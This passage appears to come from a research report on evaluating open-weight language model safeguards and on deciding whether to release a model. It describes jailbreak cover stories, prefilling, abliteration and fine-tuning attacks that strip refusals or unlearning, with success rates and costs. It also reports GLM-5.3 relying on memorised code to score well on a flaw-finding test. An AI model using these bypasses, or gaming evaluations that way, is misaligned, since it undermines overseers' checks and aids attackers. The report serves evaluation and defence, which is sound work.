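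Averaging results across attacks makes a safeguard look stronger than it is, because an attacker needs only the most effective one. If 25 attacks left a model at 34% and a 26th restored it to 65%, the average would be 35.2%.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, showed how much such results depend on the attack. Using the published TAR model and code, they repeated three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random order of the training examples. The original study had reported that two of the three failed completely. In the new runs, the best of the five attempts with each attack raised the model's score above 60%, close to the undefended score. RepNoise, another safeguard, failed similarly.

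Other small changes had large effects. Using standard training software and slightly changing the training schedule each made the attacks more reliable. TAR seemed to work mainly by destabilising the first steps of training, and an attacker can avoid that instability. An early TAR model scored about 25% on the dangerous questions in the usual test format and more than 45% when the same questions were asked as ordinary chat messages.

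A later version fixed the chat problem but gave garbled replies to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?". It scored 4.8% on school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model. On one list of harmful requests outside biology, its rate of harmful answers rose from 4.3% to 18.8%.

Qi and colleagues say such safeguards may still be useful against weaker attackers or accidents. They ask developers to state exactly what a safeguard withstands, and compare this to household safes, some of which are certified to resist an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. The TAR paper now claims resistance to hundreds of steps, down from the 5,000 that Qi and colleagues quote from an earlier version.

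#### Filtered training data

Filtering has withstood fine-tuning better than any method applied after training. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of training on biology text, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards they tested could withstand. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid one of those safeguards, circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous material. The same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores.

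They do not consider 10,000 steps a large obstacle in itself, and put more hope in the difficulty of obtaining good data. Their models were small and not competitive with others of the same size. They measured knowledge only with multiple-choice questions and similar tests. It is an open question whether a far more capable model could work out the missing knowledge for itself.

Filtered models can still use knowledge that an attacker supplies in the prompt. In a test of 1,000 questions, each paired with a scientific abstract that contained the answer, adding circuit breaking prevented this unless the attacker also fine-tuned the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could often read it without a model's help. This makes the weakness less serious for simple facts than for tasks that require combining many documents.

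OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. It filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved several biology-related data sets, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model without that halving. The filtering may not have been thorough enough, since a model can still learn a fact that appears half as often. Casper and colleagues suspect that results depend on such implementation details, and note that developers rarely publish enough about their filters for anyone to check.

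#### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench because defence papers had used very different attacks and measures. They tried 40 set-ups for each combination of attack and model, and counted only results in which the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. All 21 models, including five with added safeguards, scored 0.74 or higher on the StrongREJECT scale under at least one attack.

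Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals. Tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters suggested that size gives no protection. However, TamperBench measures refusals, so its results provide little evidence about filtered data.

The team applied seven more safeguards to three models itself, and these mostly failed too. When the researchers tuned a safeguard called Booster against a deliberately weak attack, it cut one Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, no version of Booster, tuned or untuned, brought the score below 0.82. A developer could truthfully publish only the first result and completely mislead readers about the safeguard.

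### Where a fine-tuning test goes wrong

The most common mistake is to try one training set-up and treat its failure as evidence that the model is robust. Qi and colleagues overturned published results with only five repetitions. Testers should vary the data, schedule and software as well as the random order, and report the best result along with the number of attempts. As with jailbreaks, they should choose the best set-up using one set of questions and score it on another.

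A weak training team can make a dangerous model appear safe. This risk is greater in the skill test because reinforcement learning is hard to run well and few outside evaluators have equipment comparable to OpenAI's. A team can check its competence by training the same model in a harmless skill of similar difficulty, such as diagnosing failed experiments in food science. If the model doesn't improve at that skill either, the team can't conclude anything about its dangerous skills.

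Damage to a model's general ability can make it look safer or more dangerous than it is. The TAR model in TamperBench had a worst-case harmfulness score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but before any attack it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with the undefended model's 45%. As in the abliteration tests, damage probably explains some of its apparent safety. When the researchers maximised harmfulness in Qwen3-8B without a limit on damage, one attack reduced its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, so the answers the judge rated harmful may have been useless to a criminal. The 10% limit on damage is a matter of judgement, and loosening it to 20% raised the harmfulness scores of some small models considerably.

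Training can also raise a model's test score without improving the skill being tested. Wallace and colleagues left the easier hacking puzzles out of the fine-tuned model's results because it had been trained on them. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model could score 46% on a well-known biology test by always choosing the longest answer, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone.

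Finally, the test budget may be smaller than a real attacker's. Zhang's scale of attackers extends to $10 million for large-scale malicious fine-tuning, which could be several times the budget of a seven-figure test. Attackers can also start from a version that someone else has improved, or wait for computing to become cheaper. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data was small, that their tools were simple, and that further training on the filtered documents might have achieved more. A negative result should therefore be reported with its budget, because it shows only that a particular team, with particular data and a particular amount of computing, did not produce a dangerous model.

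## Comparing the results across access levels

A tester has to try several levels of access on the same model to find out how much each one adds. Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, did this with GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests.

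*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the figures behind that range, from three methods tested 50 times each. The model complied with malicious requests in 64% of runs when the researchers told it that it was taking part in a security exercise, which is a text-only attack. It complied in 92% when they wrote the start of its reasoning as if it had already decided to help, and in every run after abliteration.

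The cover story succeeded in 32 of 50 runs, prefilling in 46 of 50, and abliteration in all 50. The 14-run difference between the cover story and prefilling is unlikely to be due to chance. The four-run difference between prefilling and abliteration is less conclusive. If the two methods worked equally well and four of their 100 runs failed, all four failures would be prefilling runs about 6% of the time.

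The three methods did not include embedding access, but this hardly affects the compliance results. Anyone who can supply embeddings can also prefill, which already succeeds in about 92% of runs, so embedding access could add at most 8 percentage points. The researchers also did not train GLM-5.3 to get better at hacking. This omission is more serious because such training might make the modified model more dangerous even if it already complied with every request.

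### Which text attack to compare against

The compliance gap between the cover story and abliteration is 36 points. In another of Anthropic's measurements, abliteration cut GLM-5.3's refusal rate on clearly harmful requests from over 90% to between 2% and 12%, so compliance rose by at least 78 points.

The two measurements used different requests, which may explain some of the difference, but the choice of text attack probably explains more. Asking directly is the weakest text-only attack. A developer who uses direct requests as the baseline attributes to abliteration answers that a cover story could also have obtained.

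The fairest baseline is the most successful text attack anyone has found for the model. The 36-point gap is closer to a comparison with that baseline, but it may still be too large, because a persistent attacker might find a story that works more than 64% of the time.

The results also depend on which requests are tested. The abliterated model complied in all 50 simulated runs but still refused up to 12% of the clearly harmful requests. CAISI called GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". It had found that the older model's refusals depended heavily on whether a request sounded malicious, a weakness that a cover story probably exploits.

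### What the abliteration cost

Anthropic spent about 2,200 GPU-hours on the abliteration, or roughly $4,400. It estimates that a team with previous experience would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200, which would mean that nearly three quarters of Anthropic's spending went toward working out how to do it.

Even the lower figure is hundreds of times the $5 maximum that Arditi and colleagues gave for finding and removing the refusal direction in a 70-billion-parameter model. Much of the difference probably comes from model size, since GLM-5.3's weights fill 141 files and need data-centre hardware. Still, a skilled developer working alone could easily afford $4,400.

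Cover stories and prefilling cost nothing beyond the expense of running the model, so an attacker who wants a few harmful answers has little reason to pay for abliteration. Abliteration makes more sense for someone who wants a model that complies without special wording, or who wants to give one to other people. According to Vonk, modified versions of GLM-5.3 appeared online within days of its release.

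The edited model did as well as the original on science questions, so the edit had not caused general damage. Showing directly that it was still as good at hacking would require repeating the hacking tests on the edited model.

### How far to trust the GLM-5.3 figures

Anthropic sells access to closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the analysis as part of a dispute with substantial commercial stakes. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wants the United States to develop more open models, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours more caution.

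That is a good reason for someone else to repeat the experiment, which anyone with the hardware can do because the weights are public. But the main finding is not surprising. Kuo and colleagues, who had no product competing with the models they tested, raised the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 73% by abliterating a model with a special safeguard.

In Anthropic's comparison with its own models, Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. But Anthropic's API does not allow prefilling, and customers do not have the weights, so only the cover story tested how Claude responds. The comparison shows that withholding access stops the other attacks, but not that Claude's refusals would survive abliteration any better.

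Z.ai had tried to make GLM-5.3 safer before publishing its weights. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the company launched the model on August 14 but held back the weights until August 28 because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. According to a wire report by Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks.

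Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can leave out the screening and monitoring. The training is in the weights, but abliteration removed most of its effect. Two more weeks of the same work might have made the cover story less successful, but probably would not have made much difference to the abliterated model.

### When a safeguard is meant to remove knowledge

Text attacks got past GLM-5.3's refusals in most runs. Unlearning resists text attacks much better, but it also fails when an attacker can change the model. Che and colleagues compared text and tampering attacks on 65 models: one public TAR model and 64 snapshots of Llama 3 8B, eight saved during each of eight unlearning methods.

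The detailed scores cover the snapshot from each method that best combined forgetting with general ability. Under the best text attack, seven of the eight snapshots scored between 27% and 39% on the biology questions, where guessing scores 25%. Under the best tampering attack, the same seven scored between 57% and 71%, with individual increases of 23 to 40 points.

Subtracting the score for guessing makes the contrast clearer. The original model scored 70%, which is 45 points above the 25% expected from guessing. On the most successful unlearned model, the best text attack reached 28%, which recovers 3 of those 45 points, or about 7%. The best tampering attack reached 66%, which recovers 41 points, or about 91%.

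Fine-tuning was especially effective, although no attack of this kind used more than 16 steps or 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points, and 64 examples are far too few to teach the subject from scratch.

TAR was the exception, with its score rising only from 29% under the best text attack to 36% under the best tampering attack. But the TAR model scored 1.2 on a 10-point test of answering questions and holding a conversation, compared with 7.8 for the original model, so it would be of little use to attackers or anyone else.

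#### Predicting text attacks that nobody has tried

Che and colleagues also tested whether developers could use tampering to anticipate text attacks they had not thought of. A tampering attack predicts text attacks if the models most vulnerable to it are also the most vulnerable to text attacks. It gives a conservative estimate if it does at least as well as text attacks on nearly every model.

A tampering attack can give an upper bound on the risk from text attacks without showing which models are more vulnerable to them. Suppose tampering raises every model's score to 66%, while text attacks raise some models to 30% and others to 40%. The tampering score is higher than every text score, but it is the same for all the models.

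In the experiment, embedding attacks, activation attacks, pruning (deleting some of the weights) and fine-tuning on harmless text all predicted how well text attacks would work. A different attack, fine-tuning on biology papers, gave a conservative estimate for all but one of the 65 models.

Both findings were weaker for the UK AI Security Institute's private text attack. Only pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text still clearly predicted its success, and the conservative estimate failed on five models.

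A developer therefore cannot treat the result of a fine-tuning test as an upper limit on what text attacks could achieve. Che and colleagues claim only that it is a conservative estimate, which text attacks could sometimes exceed. Their evidence is also closer to eight independent cases than to 65, because all but one of the 65 models are snapshots from eight training runs that began with the same model.

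A repeat of the experiment used nine ready-made versions of the same Llama model, eight of which had been trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to do better than text attacks. Nine models were too few to show whether tampering reliably predicts the success of ordinary jailbreaks. However, the tampering results correlated well with those of a private attack from the company Haize Labs that uses a conversation of several messages. A tester who has time only for single-message tampering tests may therefore learn something about attacks that use longer conversations.

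### How the gap changes with model size

Dombrowski and colleagues measured the gap in five Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and five Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. They removed refusals in two ways, by abliteration and by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. They measured compliance using 283 questions about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks. A language model generated the questions, and another model filtered out those it classified as safe.

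In biology, most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the questions. With their safeguards removed, the models complied with up to 95%, so the compliance gap was very large. The capability gap was close to zero because their scores on multiple-choice biology questions hardly changed.

The safety gap, which multiplies compliance by capability, grew with model size. When removing safeguards leaves capability unchanged, the formula is:

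safety gap = capability × (compliance after − compliance before)

The smallest Llama model answered about 55% of the biology questions correctly, and the largest about 85%. If both went from 5% compliance to 95%, the safety gap would be 0.55 × 0.90, or about 0.50, for the small model and 0.85 × 0.90, or about 0.77, for the large one. The gap is wider for the large model because it answers more questions correctly, even though its refusals are no easier to remove.

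Raw scores understate this growth because they include correct guesses. On these four-option questions, the small model scored 30 points above chance and the large model 60, so by this measure the large model had about twice as much relevant knowledge.

Extending the trend to other models calls for caution. Both families date from 2024, and the Llama series mixes versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, so its members differ in more than size. The toolkit could not modify the largest Llama on the team's eight processors, so the researchers fine-tuned a compressed version separately and could not abliterate it.

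Fine-tuning also typically lowered the rated quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, with smaller losses in larger models. Abliteration had almost no effect on quality. The safety gap measures capability only by multiple-choice scores, so it probably overstates the danger from small fine-tuned models, whose written answers got worse.

### Why nobody should average these gaps

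The table collects results from studies that tested the same model at more than one access level. Where a study tested several models or attacks, it shows the results that best illustrate the range.

| Model and study | Levels compared | Measure | Result | Gap in points | Cost of the deeper attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, Fasano and colleagues | Text-only (cover story) and prefilling | Runs in which the model complied | 64% and 92% | 28 | No training or editing |
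| GLM-5.3, Fasano and colleagues | Text-only (cover story) and abliteration | Runs in which the model complied | 64% and 100% | 36 | About $4,400, or $1,200 for an experienced team |
| Llama 3 8B after unlearning, Che and colleagues | Best text attack and best tampering attack | Correct answers on biology questions | 28% and 66% | 38 | At most 16 steps for fine-tuning attacks |
| Llama 3 8B without unlearning, Che and colleagues | Best text attack and best tampering attack | Correct answers on biology questions | 75% and 71% | −4 | At most 16 steps for fine-tuning attacks |
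| Most Llama 3 models, Dombrowski and colleagues | Text-only (direct requests) and abliteration or fine-tuning | Questions about biological weapons answered | Under 5% and up to 95% | Up to about 90 | 51 examples for fine-tuning, no training for abliteration |
| Llama 3.1 8B with SEAM, Kuo and colleagues | Text-only (direct requests) and abliteration | Harmful answers on BeaverTails | 2% and 73% | 71 | 96 versions of the edit |
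| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Struppek and colleagues | Text-only (public jailbreak) and prefilling | Harmful requests fulfilled | 100% and 99.6% | −0.4 | About 150 minutes of the attacker's time |

An average of these gaps would have no clear meaning. The two rows from Che and colleagues count correct answers, while the others measure how often a model complied. Two rows use direct requests as the baseline, which makes their gaps larger than they would be if the baseline were a good jailbreak.

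The studies also differ in the number of attempts and the judge, and Kuo and colleagues' results changed greatly with both. Each study chose its own requests, and that choice can matter a lot even for a single edited model, as GLM-5.3 shows.

Differences in safeguards matter more than any of these, because the gap depends on the safeguard as much as on the attack. The two rows for Llama 3 8B come from the same researchers, using the same attacks and questions. The gap is 38 points with unlearning and slightly negative without it, because the original model had little hidden knowledge for an attack to recover.

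A high text-only rate also limits how large a gap can be. If text attacks already succeed 64% of the time, a deeper attack can add at most 36 points. A tester can correct for this by calculating the share of remaining refusals that the deeper attack removes:

share removed = (deeper rate − text rate) ÷ (100% − text rate)

For GLM-5.3, prefilling removed 28 of the remaining 36 points, or 78%, and abliteration removed all of them. For the SEAM model, abliteration removed 71 of 98 points, or 72%. GLM-5.3 has the smaller gap under abliteration only because its initial refusals were weaker. Expressing the points removed as a share of those available makes it easier to compare access levels on one model, but does not account for differences between judges or requests.

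Across the studies, attackers can often overcome much of a model's refusal behavior with little effort, using text or prefilling, and abliteration or fine-tuning removes most of the rest. Text attacks recover very little when the safeguard is unlearning, and testers see the danger only when they alter the model. Text-only testing is therefore most misleading for developers who have used unlearning.

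These comparisons also leave out what skill training can add. In its study of gpt-oss, for instance, OpenAI removed nearly all refusals but hardly improved the model's hacking.

A developer can avoid most of these problems when testing a single model by keeping the requests, the judge and the number of attempts the same at every level. It also helps to record the result for each request, not just the overall rate. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds on 30 of 200 requests and abliteration on 150, but 10 of the jailbreak's successes are on requests that the abliterated model refuses. An attacker with the weights can use whichever method works, so the rate to report for that attacker is 160 out of 200, or 80%, rather than the 75% for abliteration alone.

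### A small gap can mean weak safeguards

A small compliance gap means that the model's safeguards hold up well against deeper access only if the success rate is low at both levels. The gap is also small when text attacks succeed so often that deeper attacks can add little.

Llama-3.3-70B is an example. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the original model complied with dangerous questions much more often than the other Llama models, which made its safety gap smaller. To see why, take two invented models that both answer 80% of knowledge questions correctly and both comply with 95% of harmful requests once someone has removed their safeguards:

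| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance before removal | 5% | 40% |
| Capability × compliance before removal | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Capability × compliance after removal | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Safety gap | 0.72 | 0.44 |

Model B is the worse model to release, even though it has the smaller gap between access levels. The two models are equally dangerous after modification, but B also helps people who download it without modifying it.

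DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a more extreme case because the text-only jailbreak had already worked every time. Reporting only the gap of −0.4 points would make the model look highly resistant to prefilling, when it had almost no resistance to either attack.

Low rates at both levels are more encouraging, but they also need checking, because the attacks may have been weak or the safeguard may have damaged the model, as happened with TAR. A tester can check whether the attacks work by running them on a similar model known to be vulnerable.

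A rule that rewarded small gaps would also encourage developers to weaken the original model's refusals, since that is the easiest way to shrink the gap. Weaker refusals make the model more dangerous without making it any harder to modify. Anyone who sets a limit for a release should therefore apply it to the success rate at each access level and to the modified model's performance on dangerous tasks, and use the gap only to explain where the safeguards fail.

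## Turning the results into a release decision

Tests at several access levels produce many success rates and scores, but the developer has a single decision to make about the weights. No common standard exists for making it. *Beyond the Binary* points out that one company can publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another company would consider too dangerous to release. A developer can get from test results to a decision in five steps:

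1. Find the highest access level whose result people can share as a file.
2. Measure how well the model performs dangerous tasks at that level.
3. Compare it with the best model that anyone can already download.
4. Add a margin for attacks that the testers did not find.
5. Choose among release, staged release and withholding.

For a model that refuses harmful requests, the first step usually leads to permanent abliteration or a short fine-tuning run. A low success rate for text prompts does not change this, because other people can download a modified copy.

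People can also share a retrained copy of the model that has greater dangerous capabilities. If a legitimate company could plausibly retrain the model for biology or security work and publish the result, the developer should measure capability on a version trained that way. A criminal group or a state would more likely keep its version private, so the developer should assess those attackers separately.

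### An example with invented attackers

Suppose 10,000 unskilled people each make one harmful request to a newly released model. The number of people is invented, as are all the capability figures below. Model A fulfils 64% of harmful requests under the best text attack, the rate Anthropic measured for GLM-5.3 with a cover story. Model B fulfils 2%. Someone uploads a modified copy of each model that fulfils every request.

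| | Requests fulfilled with text attacks alone | Requests fulfilled with the modified copy | Error from testing text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6,400 | 10,000 | 1.6-fold |
| Model B | 200 | 10,000 | 50-fold |

The better a model refuses, the more a text-only test understates what happens after someone shares a modified copy.

Not everyone will find or use the modified copy. If only one person in ten uses it and the rest attack Model B with text, the total is 1,000 + 180 = 1,180 fulfilled requests. That is still almost six times the text-only estimate, so the conclusion doesn't depend on everyone switching to the modified copy.

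A fulfilled request is not yet a harm, because the answer may be wrong or useless. The next calculation therefore includes capability, meaning here the share of fulfilled requests in which the help actually works:

working answers = users × success rate × capability

If Model B's help works 20% of the time, the modified copy gives 2,000 working answers. Abliteration hardly changes capability, so the 20% rate applies before and after it. If someone instead shares a copy with extra skill training, and its help works 26% of the time, the capability gap is 6 percentage points, or another 600 working answers.

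A working answer does little harm until someone acts on it. A fraudster still needs victims, and a hacker still needs a target that runs the vulnerable software. These obstacles reduce the number of crimes, but they are about the same whichever model the attacker used, so they matter less when a developer compares two models.

Counting in this way suits common crimes such as fraud but not biological weapons, because a single success could kill many people and nobody can estimate the number of attempts with any confidence. For such dangers, the developer needs a fixed limit on what the modified model can do.

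### Marginal risk

The third step is to measure marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Withholding a model that adds no risk would protect nobody and would deprive researchers and businesses of a useful tool. OpenAI relied partly on this reasoning when it released gpt-oss, as did Thinking Machines when it released Inkling.

The comparison has to put both models at the same access level. Suppose the best existing open-weight model, after someone has removed its refusals, gives help that works 12% of the time:

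| | Model B, text attacks only | Model B, modified copy | Best existing model, modified copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests fulfilled | 200 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Working answers | 40 | 2,000 | 1,200 |

With both models modified, Model B gives 800 more working answers than the other model. A developer who compared the first column with the third would wrongly conclude that Model B gives attackers far less than they already have.

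Testers should compare models at equal budgets as well as over equal numbers of attempts. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, one long run against a simulated network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so an attacker could make 38 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 got further in that test, but if two models were equally capable, the cheaper one would still add risk.

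#### How every release can pass

OpenAI's researchers warned in their study of gpt-oss that small steps can add up if each developer compares its model only with the latest one. For example, a rule might allow a release if the model scores at most 5 points higher than the best public model. If that public model scores 12%, ten successive releases that each add 4 points would all pass, and the public could then download a model that scores 52%.

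Something similar can happen within a few months. The DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives Z.ai's results on ExploitBench, the exploit-writing benchmark that the British and American government testers also used. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, Kimi K3 32.2% and GLM-5.3 54.4%. All three came out between June and August 2026. The release of Kimi K3 made GLM-5.3's gain look smaller, at 22 percentage points instead of the 30 it gained over GLM-5.2.

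The comparison also rewards carelessness. Once one developer has published a dangerous model without proper testing, every other developer can point to it.

A fixed reference model prevents a series of small increases from adding up to a large one. If developers allowed a total of 10 points above a model chosen on a particular date, and each release added 4 points, the third release would fail because it would be 12 points above the reference. Developers could move the reference forward once defenders had dealt with the dangers that earlier models created, for example by fixing the software flaws those models could exploit, because the old comparison would no longer describe the remaining risk.

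A benchmark score can hide the change that matters most, which is whether a model can complete a harmful task. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in Z.ai's results, but it never ran code of the attacker's choice in the government test, so the score probably includes credit for partial progress. In *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*, Blanco (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts when Anthropic tested it on the same benchmark. The testers may have set up the benchmark differently, but going from no complete exploits to dozens is a bigger change than a 22-point difference in scores would suggest. A developer should compare models on completed harmful tasks as well as on average scores.

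### Adding a margin for attacks not found

A test gives only a lower bound, so the developer has to add a margin. Part of that margin covers sampling error. If Model B's 20% success rate came from 40 successes on 200 tasks, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 26%.

Undiscovered methods are harder to allow for, and no accepted formula exists. One rough guide is how fast the score was still improving when testing stopped. If the last two weeks of work raised it from 15% to 20%, the developer might add another 5 points for what the next team would find. Together with the statistical margin, that gives 31%. The number of extra working answers then rises from 800 to 1,900, which is 10,000 × (0.31 − 0.12).

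The existing model needs a smaller margin or none, because the public has already had months to look for ways to misuse it. Using its measured score also keeps the comparison cautious. Other developers might choose a different margin, but if the calculation is public, outsiders can see how much the decision depends on the margin.

GLM-5.3 is a good argument for having a margin. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model to find software flaws. The DeepLearning.AI article adds that the model's score for exploiting them more than doubled, which the company had not intended. If a developer's own training can produce that much unplanned ability, someone else's retraining could too. AISI also says that its tests probably underestimate open-weight models slightly, because its staff made no special effort to get the best performance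 from them.

Scores can also be too high. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and tested how well GLM-5.3 could find them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Remembering the original code helps a model spot a planted change, but not a flaw that was there from the beginning.

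The memorised code gave the model an early clue in some runs but only supported a finding it had already made in others, so the true score is not simply 80% lower. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models. If the comparison model has also memorised the code, the difference between the two scores is more trustworthy than either score alone. A developer who suspects this problem should write new test material rather than subtract a guess from the score.

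### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The capability gap between open-weight and closed models affects the release decision because it gives defenders time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed model can look for the weaknesses it exploits before anyone can download an equally capable model and remove its safeguards.

AISI estimates that leading open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February 2026. The 7-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In the main simulation, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from November 2025.

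AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had only a few networks to test on, none with active defenders. It also warns that the estimate doesn't predict how quickly open-weight models will match the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

On September 17, CAISI published an assessment that rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and put it around four months behind leading US systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights on August 28, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. In Anthropic's ExploitBench test, Mythos Preview built 56 complete exploits and GLM-5.3 built 50, a difference of six in 410 attempts that chance could easily explain.

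Other tests give a longer lag. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses an index from the research group Epoch AI to place GLM-5.3 where closed models were 6 to 7 months earlier. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could finish 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular has found for an open-weight model, while GPT-6 Astra finished 9 of 10 in a slightly different test. Open-weight models may be closer to the frontier at writing a single exploit than at completing a long attack, which would fit AISI's two figures.

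Even the most recent of these estimates cover models that newer ones have since overtaken. People planning defences should use the shorter lag, because being ready too early does much less harm than being late.

The lag also limits what one developer can achieve by withholding a model. If a rival is likely to publish something equally capable in two months, withholding the model delays access to that capability by about two months. The interval that matters is between competing open-weight developers, and it can be much shorter than the gap between open and closed models. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, for example, came out about a month apart. A short delay can still be valuable if defenders use the time.

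### Has the release of GLM-5.3 done harm?

Anthropic and the AI writer Nathan Lambert disagree about how much the release of GLM-5.3 matters. Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, conclude that the model's lax safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors". They base this on what the model could do in tests and how easily they got past its refusals.

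On October 6, more than a month after the weights came out, Lambert argued in *The cyber risk discourse is broken* that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He also suggested that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked in April. He expected that a leak would have led to more security incidents, but only as an acceleration of existing trends.

The two claims are compatible because Fasano and colleagues describe what attackers could do, while Lambert describes what attackers had visibly done. Their disagreement is over how much a capability measured in tests will lead to attacks.

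A month without known attacks is only limited evidence, because victims may not notice an intrusion for weeks, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. If GLM-5.3 had contributed to three serious attacks in that month, and investigators publicly linked one attack in ten to a particular model that quickly, there would be a 73% chance of seeing no such report. With 50 attacks, the chance would be under 1%. On these invented figures, the lack of reports is strong evidence against a sudden wave of disasters but very weak evidence against a moderate rise.

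Later in October, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reported more evidence from an experiment by Epoch AI. Mozilla publishes security fixes to its Firefox browser before they reach users. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 the public record of these fixes, and the model built a website that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited it.

*Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that an open model exploited all six Firefox versions that were current between September 17 and October 26, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The model worked without human help after an initial instruction. Firefox 159 fixed the vulnerability. The attacks were experimental, but they targeted real products in general use, which makes the result much stronger evidence than a benchmark score.

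October also brought so many disclosures of critical software flaws that some people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), published on October 30, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it. He gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for a costly, forced change in how companies maintain software. He also noted that the Firefox exploit would be only one step in a real attack, because a criminal would still have to get victims to visit the website.

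That is a fair point about a single exploit, but criminals have long known how to persuade people to open a web page. It is also hard to attribute Black October to open-weight models, because defenders using AI to search their own software would also produce a surge of disclosures, and Blanco reports Lambert's observation that public records link most known AI-assisted attacks to closed models.

The evidence supports Anthropic's claim about capability and Lambert's claim that no catastrophe followed in the first weeks. But a month without a catastrophe doesn't prove that the next, more capable release will be harmless.

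### What defenders gain

A model that helps attackers find software flaws can also help defenders find them. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had discovered 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium to high severity. Some of the flaws had been there for about 40 years. Fasano and colleagues also accept that defenders can benefit from the model.

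Hugging Face has already used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's test agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated.

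A release decision should count only the benefits that depend on having the weights. Anthropic gave selected defenders hosted access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities without anyone outside the company downloading the weights. This weakens the case for publishing weights to help defenders find flaws, at least for defenders to whom a company is willing to give access.

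Open weights help defenders whom no company has selected for access, such as volunteers who maintain a small project. Defenders can also run the model on their own machines to examine confidential systems, and the provider cannot change or withdraw it during an incident. Nobody has measured these benefits on the same scale as the harms, so a developer has to use judgement to weigh one against the other.

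Defenders also have to find a flaw, repair it and get users to install the repair, while an attacker needs only one machine that is still vulnerable. Epoch's experiment worked because of the delay between repairing the flaw and getting the repair installed. A release helps defenders most where repairs reach users quickly.

### Choosing among release, staged release and withholding

In a staged release, the developer lets a few outsiders use the model first and widens access in steps. The developer can still reverse the early stages as long as nobody outside has the weights. Sending out the weights at an early stage is risky, even if they go only to approved researchers, as the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model showed.

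A staged release makes most sense if defenders can use the time to remove the danger. Defenders can repair software flaws, so a few months of early access may permanently reduce the harm. If the model could help someone make a biological weapon, a few months would change much less, because developing new vaccines and improving the screening of laboratory orders take far longer than fixing software.

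The table combines the comparison, the margin and the time defenders need. The fixed limit is the highest level of dangerous capability the developer will release under any circumstances.

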